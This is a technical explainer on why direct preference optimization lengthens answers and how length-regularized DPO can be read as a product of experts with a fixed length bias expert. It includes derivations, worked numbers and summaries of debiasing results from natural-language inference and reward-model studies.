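# Length terms in DPO-style training, read as a fixed bias expert

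## Preference training and why it lengthens answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where an annotator has marked the better answer in each pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of open models adopted it quickly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that nine of the top ten models on the Hugging Face leaderboard for open models in 2024 used DPO somewhere in their training.

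DPO tends to make a model's answers longer, often without improving them. Several variants of DPO counter this with a length term. Length-regularized DPO adds a term proportional to the difference in length between the two answers, and other variants divide by length. Such a term can be read as a second, very simple predictor that accounts for part of each label during training and is left out of the finished model.

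### Preference pairs and learned rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The annotator may be a person or another language model acting as judge, and some datasets use a rule instead, such as which of two forum answers collected more upvotes. The label records only a choice. To get from choices to scores, most work in the field relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a label is a logistic function of the reward difference:

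$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward difference between two answers is the log-odds that the first is preferred. A difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the difference, so comparisons fix the reward only up to a constant that may vary from prompt to prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that the model is a simplification, because it assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will mostly prefer A to C, while real annotators sometimes have circular preferences.

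Classical RLHF uses the model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that its score differences predict the labels. They then train the policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt) to produce high-scoring answers, subject to a charge for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model:

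$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log-ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes it. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy soon produces different ones. The pipeline also takes a lot of memory and computation. The usual algorithm keeps four models in memory at once and generates fresh answers at every training step (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). DPO needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of pairs.

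### The DPO loss in four steps

The derivation starts from the fact that the KL-regularized problem above has an exact solution. For a given reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this back shows why: the objective for a prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and the divergence vanishes only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy, in other words, is the reference model with each answer weighted up or down according to its reward.

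Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in that difference. This avoids having to compute $Z(x)$, which nobody can do because it is a sum over every possible answer.

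What remains is a formula for the probability of a label in terms of two language models. The last step puts the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

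The quantity $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of an answer; no separate network computes it. The margin $u$ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\sigma(u)$ is the predicted probability of the label. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 6 relative to the reference model, and that of the rejected answer by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.5 and the predicted probability is 62 per cent. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift gives a margin of 2.5 and a probability of 92 per cent. So $\beta$ scales the implicit reward, and it also affects how far the policy moves from the reference model, because with a smaller $\beta$ the policy has to move further to fit the same labels.

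A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is the probability the current policy assigns to the wrong label, so a pair with a confidently correct prediction contributes almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

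The cancellation in the third step removes only what the two answers have in common, so their difference in length remains. If annotators favor longer answers, that preference goes into the implicit reward along with everything else they like.

### Where length enters

Annotators tend to prefer the longer answer, though usually by less than the trained models' behaviour would suggest. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the rule "always pick the longer answer" agrees with the label. It agreed in 55.7 per cent of pairs in WebGPT (human judgments of answers to open questions), 59.6 per cent in a set of technical questions with upvotes as labels, and 63.1 per cent in RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues.

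AI judges favour longer answers more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people and twelve language models compare the same answers in seven languages. People chose the longer answer in 60.2 per cent of comparisons and the models in 64.9 per cent. When judging overall quality, the two groups hardly differed if the answers were within a quarter of each other in length, but if one answer was at least twice as long, the models favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. AI judges also score many benchmarks, so some benchmarks now report length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if the answers were equally long.

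The length gap between preferred and rejected answers can be wide in recent training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports on the unfiltered pairs behind a family of open models. In the part with AI labels, the 80th percentile of the length difference was 538 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The gap looks quite different in two widely used early datasets that Park and colleagues measured before training on them. These were Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and Reddit TL;DR, which consists of short summaries of forum posts.

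| Length in tokens | Preferred, mean | Rejected, mean | Preferred, median | Rejected, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-harmless | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 |

The difference in mean length is about 8 per cent in the summaries and 5 per cent in the dialogue data, where it is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 74 tokens. Yet when Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with plain DPO, its answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. On the dialogue task, most of the lengthening happened within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data).

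Labels with a 5 per cent tilt do not obviously explain a doubling. Part of the explanation may lie in the loss. A language model assigns an answer the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio in the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

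Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this sum makes DPO depend on length beyond any bias in the labels. They say the sum overstates the margin when the preferred answer is longer and understates it when the preferred answer is shorter. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a recent small model, gives the same reason for abandoning the summed reward.

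Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (6 - 4) = 0.2$ in favour of the longer answer. If training instead lowers every token's log-probability by 0.02, the margin is 0.2 in favour of the shorter one. The sum therefore does not inherently favour longer or shorter answers. It multiplies the average change per token by the number of tokens, which gives the policy an easy way to fit labels that favour length. For example, the policy can make the end-of-answer token slightly less likely wherever an answer could plausibly stop. Every token that continues the answer then becomes slightly more likely, so longer answers gain implicit reward and the policy writes longer answers.

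The best evidence that the sum matters in practice is an experiment by Lu and colleagues that kept the labels fixed. They took 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI ratings, in which the preferred answer was always the shorter one. Plain DPO on these pairs lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 49.7 to 40.6. When they instead computed the margin from equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens in the two answers, the average after training on the same pairs was 49.7. The experiment used only one model and a deliberately skewed dataset, but the labels cannot explain the difference between the two runs.

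Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer another, less convincing explanation. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that the derivative grows as the probability shrinks, so long answers, being less probable, seem to dominate. But the gradient for the model's parameters is computed through log-probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to log-probability has the same size for both answers, $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$.

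### Labels, rewards and outputs

People use "length bias" to mean a preference for longer answers in the labels, the same preference in the learned reward, or long outputs from the trained policy. These often occur together, but each can occur alone, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A reward model can favour long answers much more strongly than its training labels do. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on their three datasets and correlated the scores with length across several answers to the same prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for the technical questions and 0.67 for RLCD, so it was strongest for WebGPT, whose labels favoured length least. They then discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every length difference. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy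 fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. They trace the problem to how reward models learn: most pairs are hard, the longer answer tends to be preferred in the few easy ones, and the model's confident predictions, including the wrong ones, also favour the longer answer.

DPO learns an implicit reward, and its relation to length depends on which answers are measured. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation on the training pairs, but on answers written by the trained policy, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variance in implicit reward. They interpret this as a failure to extrapolate beyond the training data. Some of it must be arithmetic, though, because the expected log-ratio of each token is never negative on a policy's own samples, so their sum tends to grow with the number of tokens. The same caution applies to *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit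 Rewards* (2024), which used the implicit reward to rank new answers and got winners that were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. In UltraFeedback, which the paper uses as an example of good preference data, the length differences were almost symmetric around zero.

Answer length depends on more than the reward. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, models trained with a smaller $\beta$ wrote longer answers on the same data. The starting model matters as well. Lu and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback with two models. Tulu2-13B's average answer grew from 262 to 372 tokens, while Llama3-8B-Instruct's barely changed, from 421 to 422, probably because its developers had already put it through preference training.

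### Bias or value

None of this shows that a preference for longer answers is a mistake. A longer answer can cover a case that the shorter one leaves out, and Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimize where it goes with informativeness. In one experiment, they replaced the learned reward with a score based only on closeness to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the real reward did (56 against 58 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, with AI judges), which casts doubt on both the judges and the learned reward. But training for length evidently also changed what the answers contained, because the length-only model's answers, which averaged 118 tokens, did better than the longest of eight samples from the starting model, which averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent.

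*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether verbosity alone leads a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer, which is a narrower target than indifference to length. It uses school mathematics questions, where one can lengthen or shorten a solution without making it wrong. Some current reward models fail in the opposite direction and penalize length. This test needs an answer key, which most prompts lack. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data alone cannot fully separate a spurious feature from one that matters, especially when the feature is one like length, through which several influences on quality act at once.

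Comparing AI judges with people helps a little in separating length bias from the value of longer answers. Mikhailov and colleagues found that AI judges chose the longer answer 4.7 points more often than people did, and that gap is bias if human choices are the standard. But people still chose the longer answer about six times in ten, and Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content varied together in those answers. Anyone who corrects the loss for length has to decide how much of that human preference is bias and how much reflects the value of the longer answers.

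## What a bias expert is

A bias expert is a predictor whose only input is a feature suspected of biasing the labels, such as the difference in length between two answers. During training, developers combine its prediction with the main model's and fit the combination to the labels. Training then doesn't push the main model to learn the part of the feature's effect on the labels that the bias expert accounts for. Afterward, developers discard the bias expert and keep the main model.

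### Multiplying predictions

The rule for combining the two comes from Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*. A product of experts multiplies the probabilities of several simpler models and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p(d) = \frac{\prod_m f_m(d)}{\sum_c \prod_m f_m(c)}$$

Here $f_m(d)$ is the probability that expert $m$ gives to the outcome $d$, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes $c$. The more familiar way to combine models is a mixture, which takes a weighted average of their distributions. A product can be more sharply peaked than any of its experts, but a mixture can't. So each expert in a product can be vague about most things, as long as it is informative about something. In Hinton's example, a model of sentences, one expert makes the tenses agree and another makes the subject and verb agree in number.

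A preference label has only two possible values, which makes the product very simple. Suppose one expert gives the label probability $\sigma(u)$ and the other gives it $\sigma(b)$. They give the opposite label $\sigma(-u)$ and $\sigma(-b)$. Since $\sigma(-z)/\sigma(z) = e^{-z}$, dividing top and bottom by $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(b)$ yields

$$\frac{\sigma(u)\,\sigma(b)}{\sigma(u)\,\sigma(b) + \sigma(-u)\,\sigma(-b)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}e^{-b}} = \sigma(u+b)$$

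Multiplying two experts' probabilities and renormalizing is the same as adding their log-odds. If one expert gives an outcome 70 per cent and the other gives it 80, the odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 multiply to 28 to 3, or about 90 per cent. An expert at 50 per cent has log-odds of zero, so it doesn't change the result.

### Train together, deploy alone

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used the product to stop classifiers from relying on known quirks of their training data. One example is MNLI, a large dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the two sentences share many words, the label is usually "follows", and models trained on MNLI learn to rely on shared words.

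The recipe has two stages. Clark and colleagues first train a small classifier on the suspect features alone, which for MNLI means a few measures of word overlap. They then freeze this bias expert and train the main model on the product of the two predictions,

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

where $p$ and $b$ here stand for the lists of probabilities that the main model and the bias expert give to the possible labels. The loss depends on $\hat p$, but only the main model's parameters change. At test time they use $p$ alone.

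The gradient shows what this does. For a two-way label, the loss on one example is $-\log\sigma(u+b)$, where $u$ and $b$ are now the log-odds that the main model and the bias expert give to the correct label. As in plain DPO, the size of its derivative with respect to $u$ is the predicted probability of the wrong label, which is now $\sigma(-u-b)$. At the start of training, with $u = 0$, the size depends only on the bias expert:

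| Bias expert's probability for the correct label | $b$ | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 3 | 0.05 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 per cent | −3 | 0.95 |

An example that the bias expert gets confidently right moves the main model about a twentieth as much as one it gets confidently wrong. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes the same three cases and adds that a confidently wrong bias expert keeps the gradient large even after the main model classifies the example correctly by itself. For instance, with $b = -3$ and $u = 3$, the gradient's size is still 0.5.

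The loss is lowest when $\sigma(u+b)$ equals the actual frequency of the label, so the main model's log-odds $u$ are the log-odds in the data minus the bias expert's log-odds $b$. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) states that, for any number of classes, the best main model's prediction is proportional to the data's probability divided by the bias expert's. Suppose the only regularity in a set of preference pairs is that the longer answer wins 75 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 1.1. The main model learns a preference of 1.1 for the longer answer if there is no bias expert, and no preference if a length expert supplies the 1.1.

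A drawback is that the main model might have learned something useful from the examples with small gradients. Clark and colleagues note that the method in effect shrinks the training set. Sanh and colleagues tested an extreme case by prefixing MNLI examples with a symbol that usually gave away the label. Training on the product helped when the symbol was correct for most examples, but as that share approached 100 per cent, too few counterexamples remained and accuracy still fell.

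### The independence premise

The subtraction follows from the loss, but the claim that the remainder is the model one wants needs a separate argument. Clark and colleagues justify it with a short derivation. Let $c$ be the label, $x^b$ the bias feature and $x^{-b}$ everything else about the input.

1. The bias feature and the rest together contain all the information in the input, so $p(c \mid x) = p(c \mid x^b, x^{-b})$.
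2. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b})$.
3. Given the label, the bias feature and the rest of the input are independent, so $p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) = p(x^b \mid c)$.
4. By Bayes' rule again, $p(x^b \mid c)$ is proportional to $p(c \mid x^b)/p(c)$.
5. All labels are equally common, so $p(c)$ drops out.

The result is $p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(c \mid x^b)$. If the bias expert supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$, the main model is left with the prediction from everything except the bias feature. For preference pairs, the premise that could fail is independence, since Bayes' rule requires no assumption about the data and the labels are equally common when the answers are in arbitrary order.

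For answer length, the premise is that among pairs where annotators preferred the first answer, nothing else about the two answers helps predict which is longer. This is false, because extra length often comes with extra content. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that annotators are often told to choose the more informative answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that users sometimes ask explicitly for a long answer.

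Subtracting a length expert's log-odds can make the main model penalize length even when the annotators had no length bias. Suppose that in every pair, exactly one answer covers an important extra case, and annotators choose that answer 80 per cent of the time, regardless of length. Suppose also that this fuller answer is the longer one in 90 per cent of pairs. The longer answer then wins in $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74$ per cent of pairs, so a length expert fitted to these labels gives it log-odds of 1.05. The main model should give the fuller answer log-odds of 1.39, or 80 per cent. After the subtraction, it gives only 0.34, or 58 per cent, when the fuller answer is also the longer one. When the fuller answer is the shorter one, the length expert's log-odds are added instead, and the main model gives it 92 per cent.

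Clark and colleagues tested a different failure of independence with artificial data. They put a token at the start of the second sentence in each MNLI example, and the bias expert saw only this token. In 80 per cent of examples, the token matched the label 90 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent, the token was random, and a marker at the end of the sentence identified these examples. The marker was in the main model's input, so the model learned to cancel out the bias expert's prediction on marked examples. There it gave the class suggested by the token an average probability of 22.5 per cent, whereas a model that ignored the token would have given 33 per cent.

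The same could happen with length. If a prompt asks for a one-word answer, annotators may not favour the longer answer, but a length expert that doesn't use the prompt still predicts that they will. To fit the labels, the main model has to offset that prediction by favouring shorter answers, and it keeps this tendency after the length expert is removed.

### Frozen, jointly trained or fixed by hand

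Clark and colleagues fit the bias expert first and then freeze it. Its strength then comes from the data, but the result depends on how well calibrated it is. If it is well calibrated, the labels to which it gives 80 per cent probability are correct 80 per cent of the time. Xiong and colleagues prove that once the calibration error passes a certain threshold, any further error makes the debiased model agree less often with the prediction from the legitimate features. The threshold tends to be lower when those features leave the label uncertain, as they often do in preference data. Xiong and colleagues also found that the commonly used bias experts were poorly calibrated on two language datasets.

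Overconfidence also harms accuracy on ordinary data. Xiong and colleagues show that the main model picks a different label from the ideal predictor exactly when the bias expert gives the ideal label more probability than the data warrant. If a label is correct 70 per cent of the time and the bias expert gives it a probability of 75 per cent, the main model gives it 44 per cent and chooses the other label. One of their remedies is temperature scaling, which divides all of the bias expert's log-odds by a single fitted number. For a length expert, this amounts to changing the length coefficient.

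The bias expert can also be too capable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, warn that a large bias expert may learn useful features along with the bias, and that the product then removes both. On MNLI examples chosen to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, their main model scored 28.6 per cent without a bias expert, 45.3 with a tiny neural network as the bias expert and 37.8 with one as large as the main model. No single size was best for every bias. A length expert whose only input is one number can't learn content directly, but it can still pick up whatever correlates with length, as in the example of the extra case.

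Another option is to train both models at once. With the extra case, this could work better than freezing the bias expert, because length adds nothing to the prediction once the main model has learned to recognize the fuller answer. But the loss depends only on the sum $u + b$, so a main model that can represent the bias may learn some or all of it in place of the bias expert. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) applies joint training inside DPO, with a learned bias strength.

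Finally, the developer can choose the length expert's strength, as in length-regularized DPO, where the length coefficient is a setting like the learning rate. This avoids competition between the two models during training, but no step checks the length expert against the labels, so its calibration depends on the developer's choice.

### The learned-mixin

Because the independence premise is often too strong, Clark and colleagues also tried a version that adjusts the bias expert's strength from one example to the next. They call it the learned-mixin:

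$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big)$$

For a two-way label this is $\sigma(u + g(x)\,b)$. The main model computes the weight $g(x)$ from its representation of the input, using a function whose output is always positive so that the weight can't reverse the bias expert's prediction. A weight of 1 gives the plain product. On the artificial data with the marker, the weight was 0.00 for marked examples and averaged 1.91 for the others. On marked examples, the main model now gave 34.5 per cent to the class suggested by the token, close to the unbiased 33 per cent. In preference training, a learned-mixin would be a length coefficient that varies with the prompt and the answers.

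Because $g(x)$ is trainable, the main model can still learn the bias. If $g(x)$ is zero everywhere, the bias expert has no influence and the loss reduces to the ordinary one. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on a reading-comprehension task, where the average weight fell to 0.13. They therefore added a penalty proportional to the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the bias expert's prediction after weighting. The entropy is highest when the weight is zero, so the penalty pushes the weight up, and on the same task the average rose to 5.16. The developer has to set the strength of the penalty, which brings back a hand-chosen number. Xiong and colleagues also note that with a trainable $g(x)$, the learned-mixin no longer guarantees that the main model learns the data's probability divided by the bias expert's.

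### Results on the original tests

Clark and colleagues tested each method on data where the bias no longer helps and, where possible, on ordinary data that resemble the training set. The table gives both scores as percentages, with the score on ordinary data second.

| Training data and shifted test | No bias expert | Product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI with an artificial hint | 69.4 / 86.5 | 76.3 / 81.3 | 76.3 / 81.4 | 76.8 / 77.7 |
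| MNLI with a hint and a marker | 63.2 / 87.9 | 71.9 / 85.0 | 75.8 / 77.7 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| MNLI; test defeats word overlap | 62.4 / 84.2 | 67.9 / 83.0 | 64.0 / 84.3 | 66.2 / 84.0 |
| Reading comprehension; test adds distracting sentences | 42.5 / 80.6 | 47.2 / 78.6 | 42.3 / 80.4 | 51.8 / 75.9 |
| Trivia questions; test asks about locations, absent from training | 41.2 / 59.3 | 44.4 / 60.0 | 41.2 / 61.6 | 47.8 / 57.7 |
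| Questions about images; test changes the typical answers | 39.2 / – | 39.9 / – | 48.7 / – | 52.1 / – |

The plain product improved every score on the shifted tests, though by less than a point on the image questions. The learned-mixin with the penalty usually gained more, but it lost 4.7 points on the ordinary reading-comprehension test. On the artificial data, a loss on the ordinary test is expected because the main model no longer uses a hint that still works there. Clark and colleagues interpret the losses on natural data the same way, since the shortcuts help on data that resemble the training set.

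The last column is probably too favourable, because Clark and colleagues had no separate data with a similar shift and so chose the strength of the penalty on the test sets. The chosen values ranged from 0.005 to 2. The product wasn't always the best simple method: on the word-overlap test it scored 67.9 per cent, while giving less weight to examples that the bias expert got right scored 69.2.

All of these experiments require someone to identify the bias beforehand. Sanh and colleagues avoided this by using a general language model with only 4 million parameters as the bias expert, expecting a small model to learn mostly shortcuts. They examined 1,000 training examples that it got confidently wrong. In 43 per cent, it had predicted "contradiction" for a sentence with a negation, and in another 43 per cent, "follows" for sentences with many shared words. Both are well-known shortcuts in MNLI.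 Training the main model in a product with this expert raised its accuracy from 26.7 to 56.4 per cent on test cases where word overlap points to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 98.1 to 81.1 per cent where word overlap points to the right answer, and from 84.5 to 81.4 per cent on ordinary MNLI.

### Reward models

Shen, Zheng and colleagues brought the idea to RLHF in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023). Their main reward model is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and their bias expert is a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ. The bias expert reads the full text, but with random noise added to each token's numerical representation, which is meant to blur the meaning and leave the length intact. Its small size and higher learning rate are supposed to steer it further towards simple patterns. The two networks train together on preference pairs, and only the main one provides rewards during reinforcement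 learning. The published formula multiplies the two networks' scores for each answer before comparing the answers, so the loss isn't exactly $-\log\sigma(u+b)$.

The method reduced the growth in answer length during reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. Answers from a version of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, had an average length of 513 on Anthropic's helpful-harmless prompts. Training raised the average to 689 with an ordinary reward model and to 586 with the debiased one. Human evaluators preferred the answers from the model trained with the debiased reward 57.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, though Shen and colleagues collected only a limited number of human judgments. The correlation between reward and length fell in all three models they tested, for example from 0.39 to 0.30 in BLOOMZ.

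The bias expert clearly learned length: a policy trained on its rewards alone wrote answers with an average length of 684, almost as long as those from the ordinary reward model. It probably learned something about content too. When Shen and colleagues compared experts of different sizes, the bias expert's accuracy stayed within one point of the main model's, and at 7.1 billion parameters it was 66.7 per cent against 67.5. Length alone would probably not give that accuracy, since Zhao, Cai and colleagues report that the longer answer wins in only 58 per cent of test pairs from a version of the same dataset. Discarding the expert may therefore also remove some information about content from the reward.

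Later comparisons of this method have had mixed results. Li and colleagues used it as a baseline, training policies from two starting models and averaging their scores on nine benchmarks. The method scored slightly lower than an ordinary open reward model from one starting model (63.1 against 63.3) and slightly higher from the other (57.9 against 56.9). *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. The task was to pick the best of 16 solutions. Average accuracy rose from 57.9 to 59.2 per cent for solutions from one model but fell for those from two others, from 48.2 to 46.3 and from 44.8 to 43.9.

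CoLD itself keeps the noisy bias expert but also trains it to correlate with length, and trains the main reward model not to. Unlike Shen and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues still use the bias expert after training, to calculate how much to subtract from each score. They also subtract a fixed, hand-set penalty per token as a safeguard, because a learned bias expert can be unreliable on steps much longer than those in its training data. CoLD improved accuracy for all three sources of solutions, to 61.5, 49.3 and 45.9 per cent, and selected shorter solutions.

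Zhao, Cai and colleagues replaced the noisy text with length alone. They trained an ordinary reward model and fitted a small network to predict its score from the number of tokens. They then alternated between refitting the network and training the reward model to be uncorrelated with the network's predictions. The small network has the same restricted input as a length expert, but the method isn't a product of experts because the two predictions are never multiplied. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 80.7 to 73.6 per cent on pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer and rose from 56.9 to 65.7 per cent where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.1 to 69.8 per cent.

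The fitted curve also suggests what shape a length expert should have. The reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases declined slightly. A length expert that adds the same log-odds for every extra token matches the first part of the curve, but for longer answers it would correct for a bias that this reward model hardly had.

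## Length-regularized DPO as an exact product of two experts

The length expert in length-regularized DPO (R-DPO) adds the same amount to the log-odds of the longer answer for every extra token. The developer chooses that amount, the length coefficient $\alpha$, before training. Park and colleagues derived the method from a penalty on long answers, without using products of experts, but the resulting loss has exactly that form.

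### From a length penalty to the loss

The derivation repeats the one for DPO with a different objective. Besides the KL penalty, the objective now subtracts $\alpha$ for every token of the answer, whose length is $|y|$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Park and colleagues assume that $r$ is still the reward behind the annotators' choices. The penalty therefore changes what the policy should maximize but not how the labels came about. With $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$, the best policy is

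$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha |y|}{\beta}\right)$$

The value of $Z(x)$ differs from the one in DPO, but it still depends only on the prompt. Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ moves the length term to the other side of the equation, where its sign is positive:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha |y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

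In the difference between the two answers' rewards, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels as before, and the two length terms leave $\alpha$ times the difference in length. With the policy under training in the place of $\pi^*$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u + \alpha D)\big], \qquad D = |y_w| - |y_l|$$

Here $u$ is the same margin as in DPO, and $D$ is positive when the annotator preferred the longer answer. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives plain DPO. The new term adds negligible computation because it needs only two token counts.

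Park and colleagues note that the same steps work if the length penalty is replaced by any other function of the prompt and the answer. Ferrara and colleagues, who use the same substitution for annotator bias, point out that it works because the extra term is added to the reward. A bias that multiplied the reward would not pass through the derivation unchanged.

### The two factors

Multiplying two predictions for a two-way label and renormalizing amounts to adding their log-odds, so the predicted probability in R-DPO is

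$$\sigma(u + \alpha D) = \frac{\sigma(u)\,\sigma(\alpha D)}{\sigma(u)\,\sigma(\alpha D) + \sigma(-u)\,\sigma(-\alpha D)}$$

The factor $\sigma(u)$ is the prediction plain DPO would make with the same policy. The factor $\sigma(\alpha D)$ is the length expert's prediction, which depends only on the two token counts. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the length expert gives an answer with 100 extra tokens a 73 per cent chance of winning, and one with 300 extra tokens a 95 per cent chance. For answers of equal length it gives 50 per cent, which has no effect on the product. The equation is exact for every pair, policy and value of $\alpha$.

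Park and colleagues describe R-DPO as a DPO counterpart of Shen and colleagues' method, but unlike that method, R-DPO is an exact product of two experts. It also skips the stage in which Clark and colleagues fit the bias expert to the labels. Discarding the expert takes no extra step because the length term occurs only in the loss, and the trained policy generates answers without it.

### Why the penalty has a plus sign

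The term $\alpha D$ raises the predicted probability of a longer winner, which looks like a sign error when the term is called a length penalty. Ferrara and colleagues call it that, and so do Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, which applies the same loss over several rounds of training.

Adding $\alpha D$ is correct because training changes only $u$. Suppose the longer answer wins 73 per cent of otherwise equal pairs with a gap of 100 tokens, which is log-odds of 1. A length expert with $\alpha = 0.01$ accounts for all of this preference, so the policy's margin can stay at 0. If the loss subtracted $\alpha D$ instead, the policy would need a margin of 2 to match the same labels, and it would favour length twice as strongly as the annotators do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues explain their loss in the same way. They argue that $u + \alpha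 D$ converges to the same reward difference whatever the value of $\alpha$, so a positive $D$ leaves a smaller margin for the policy.

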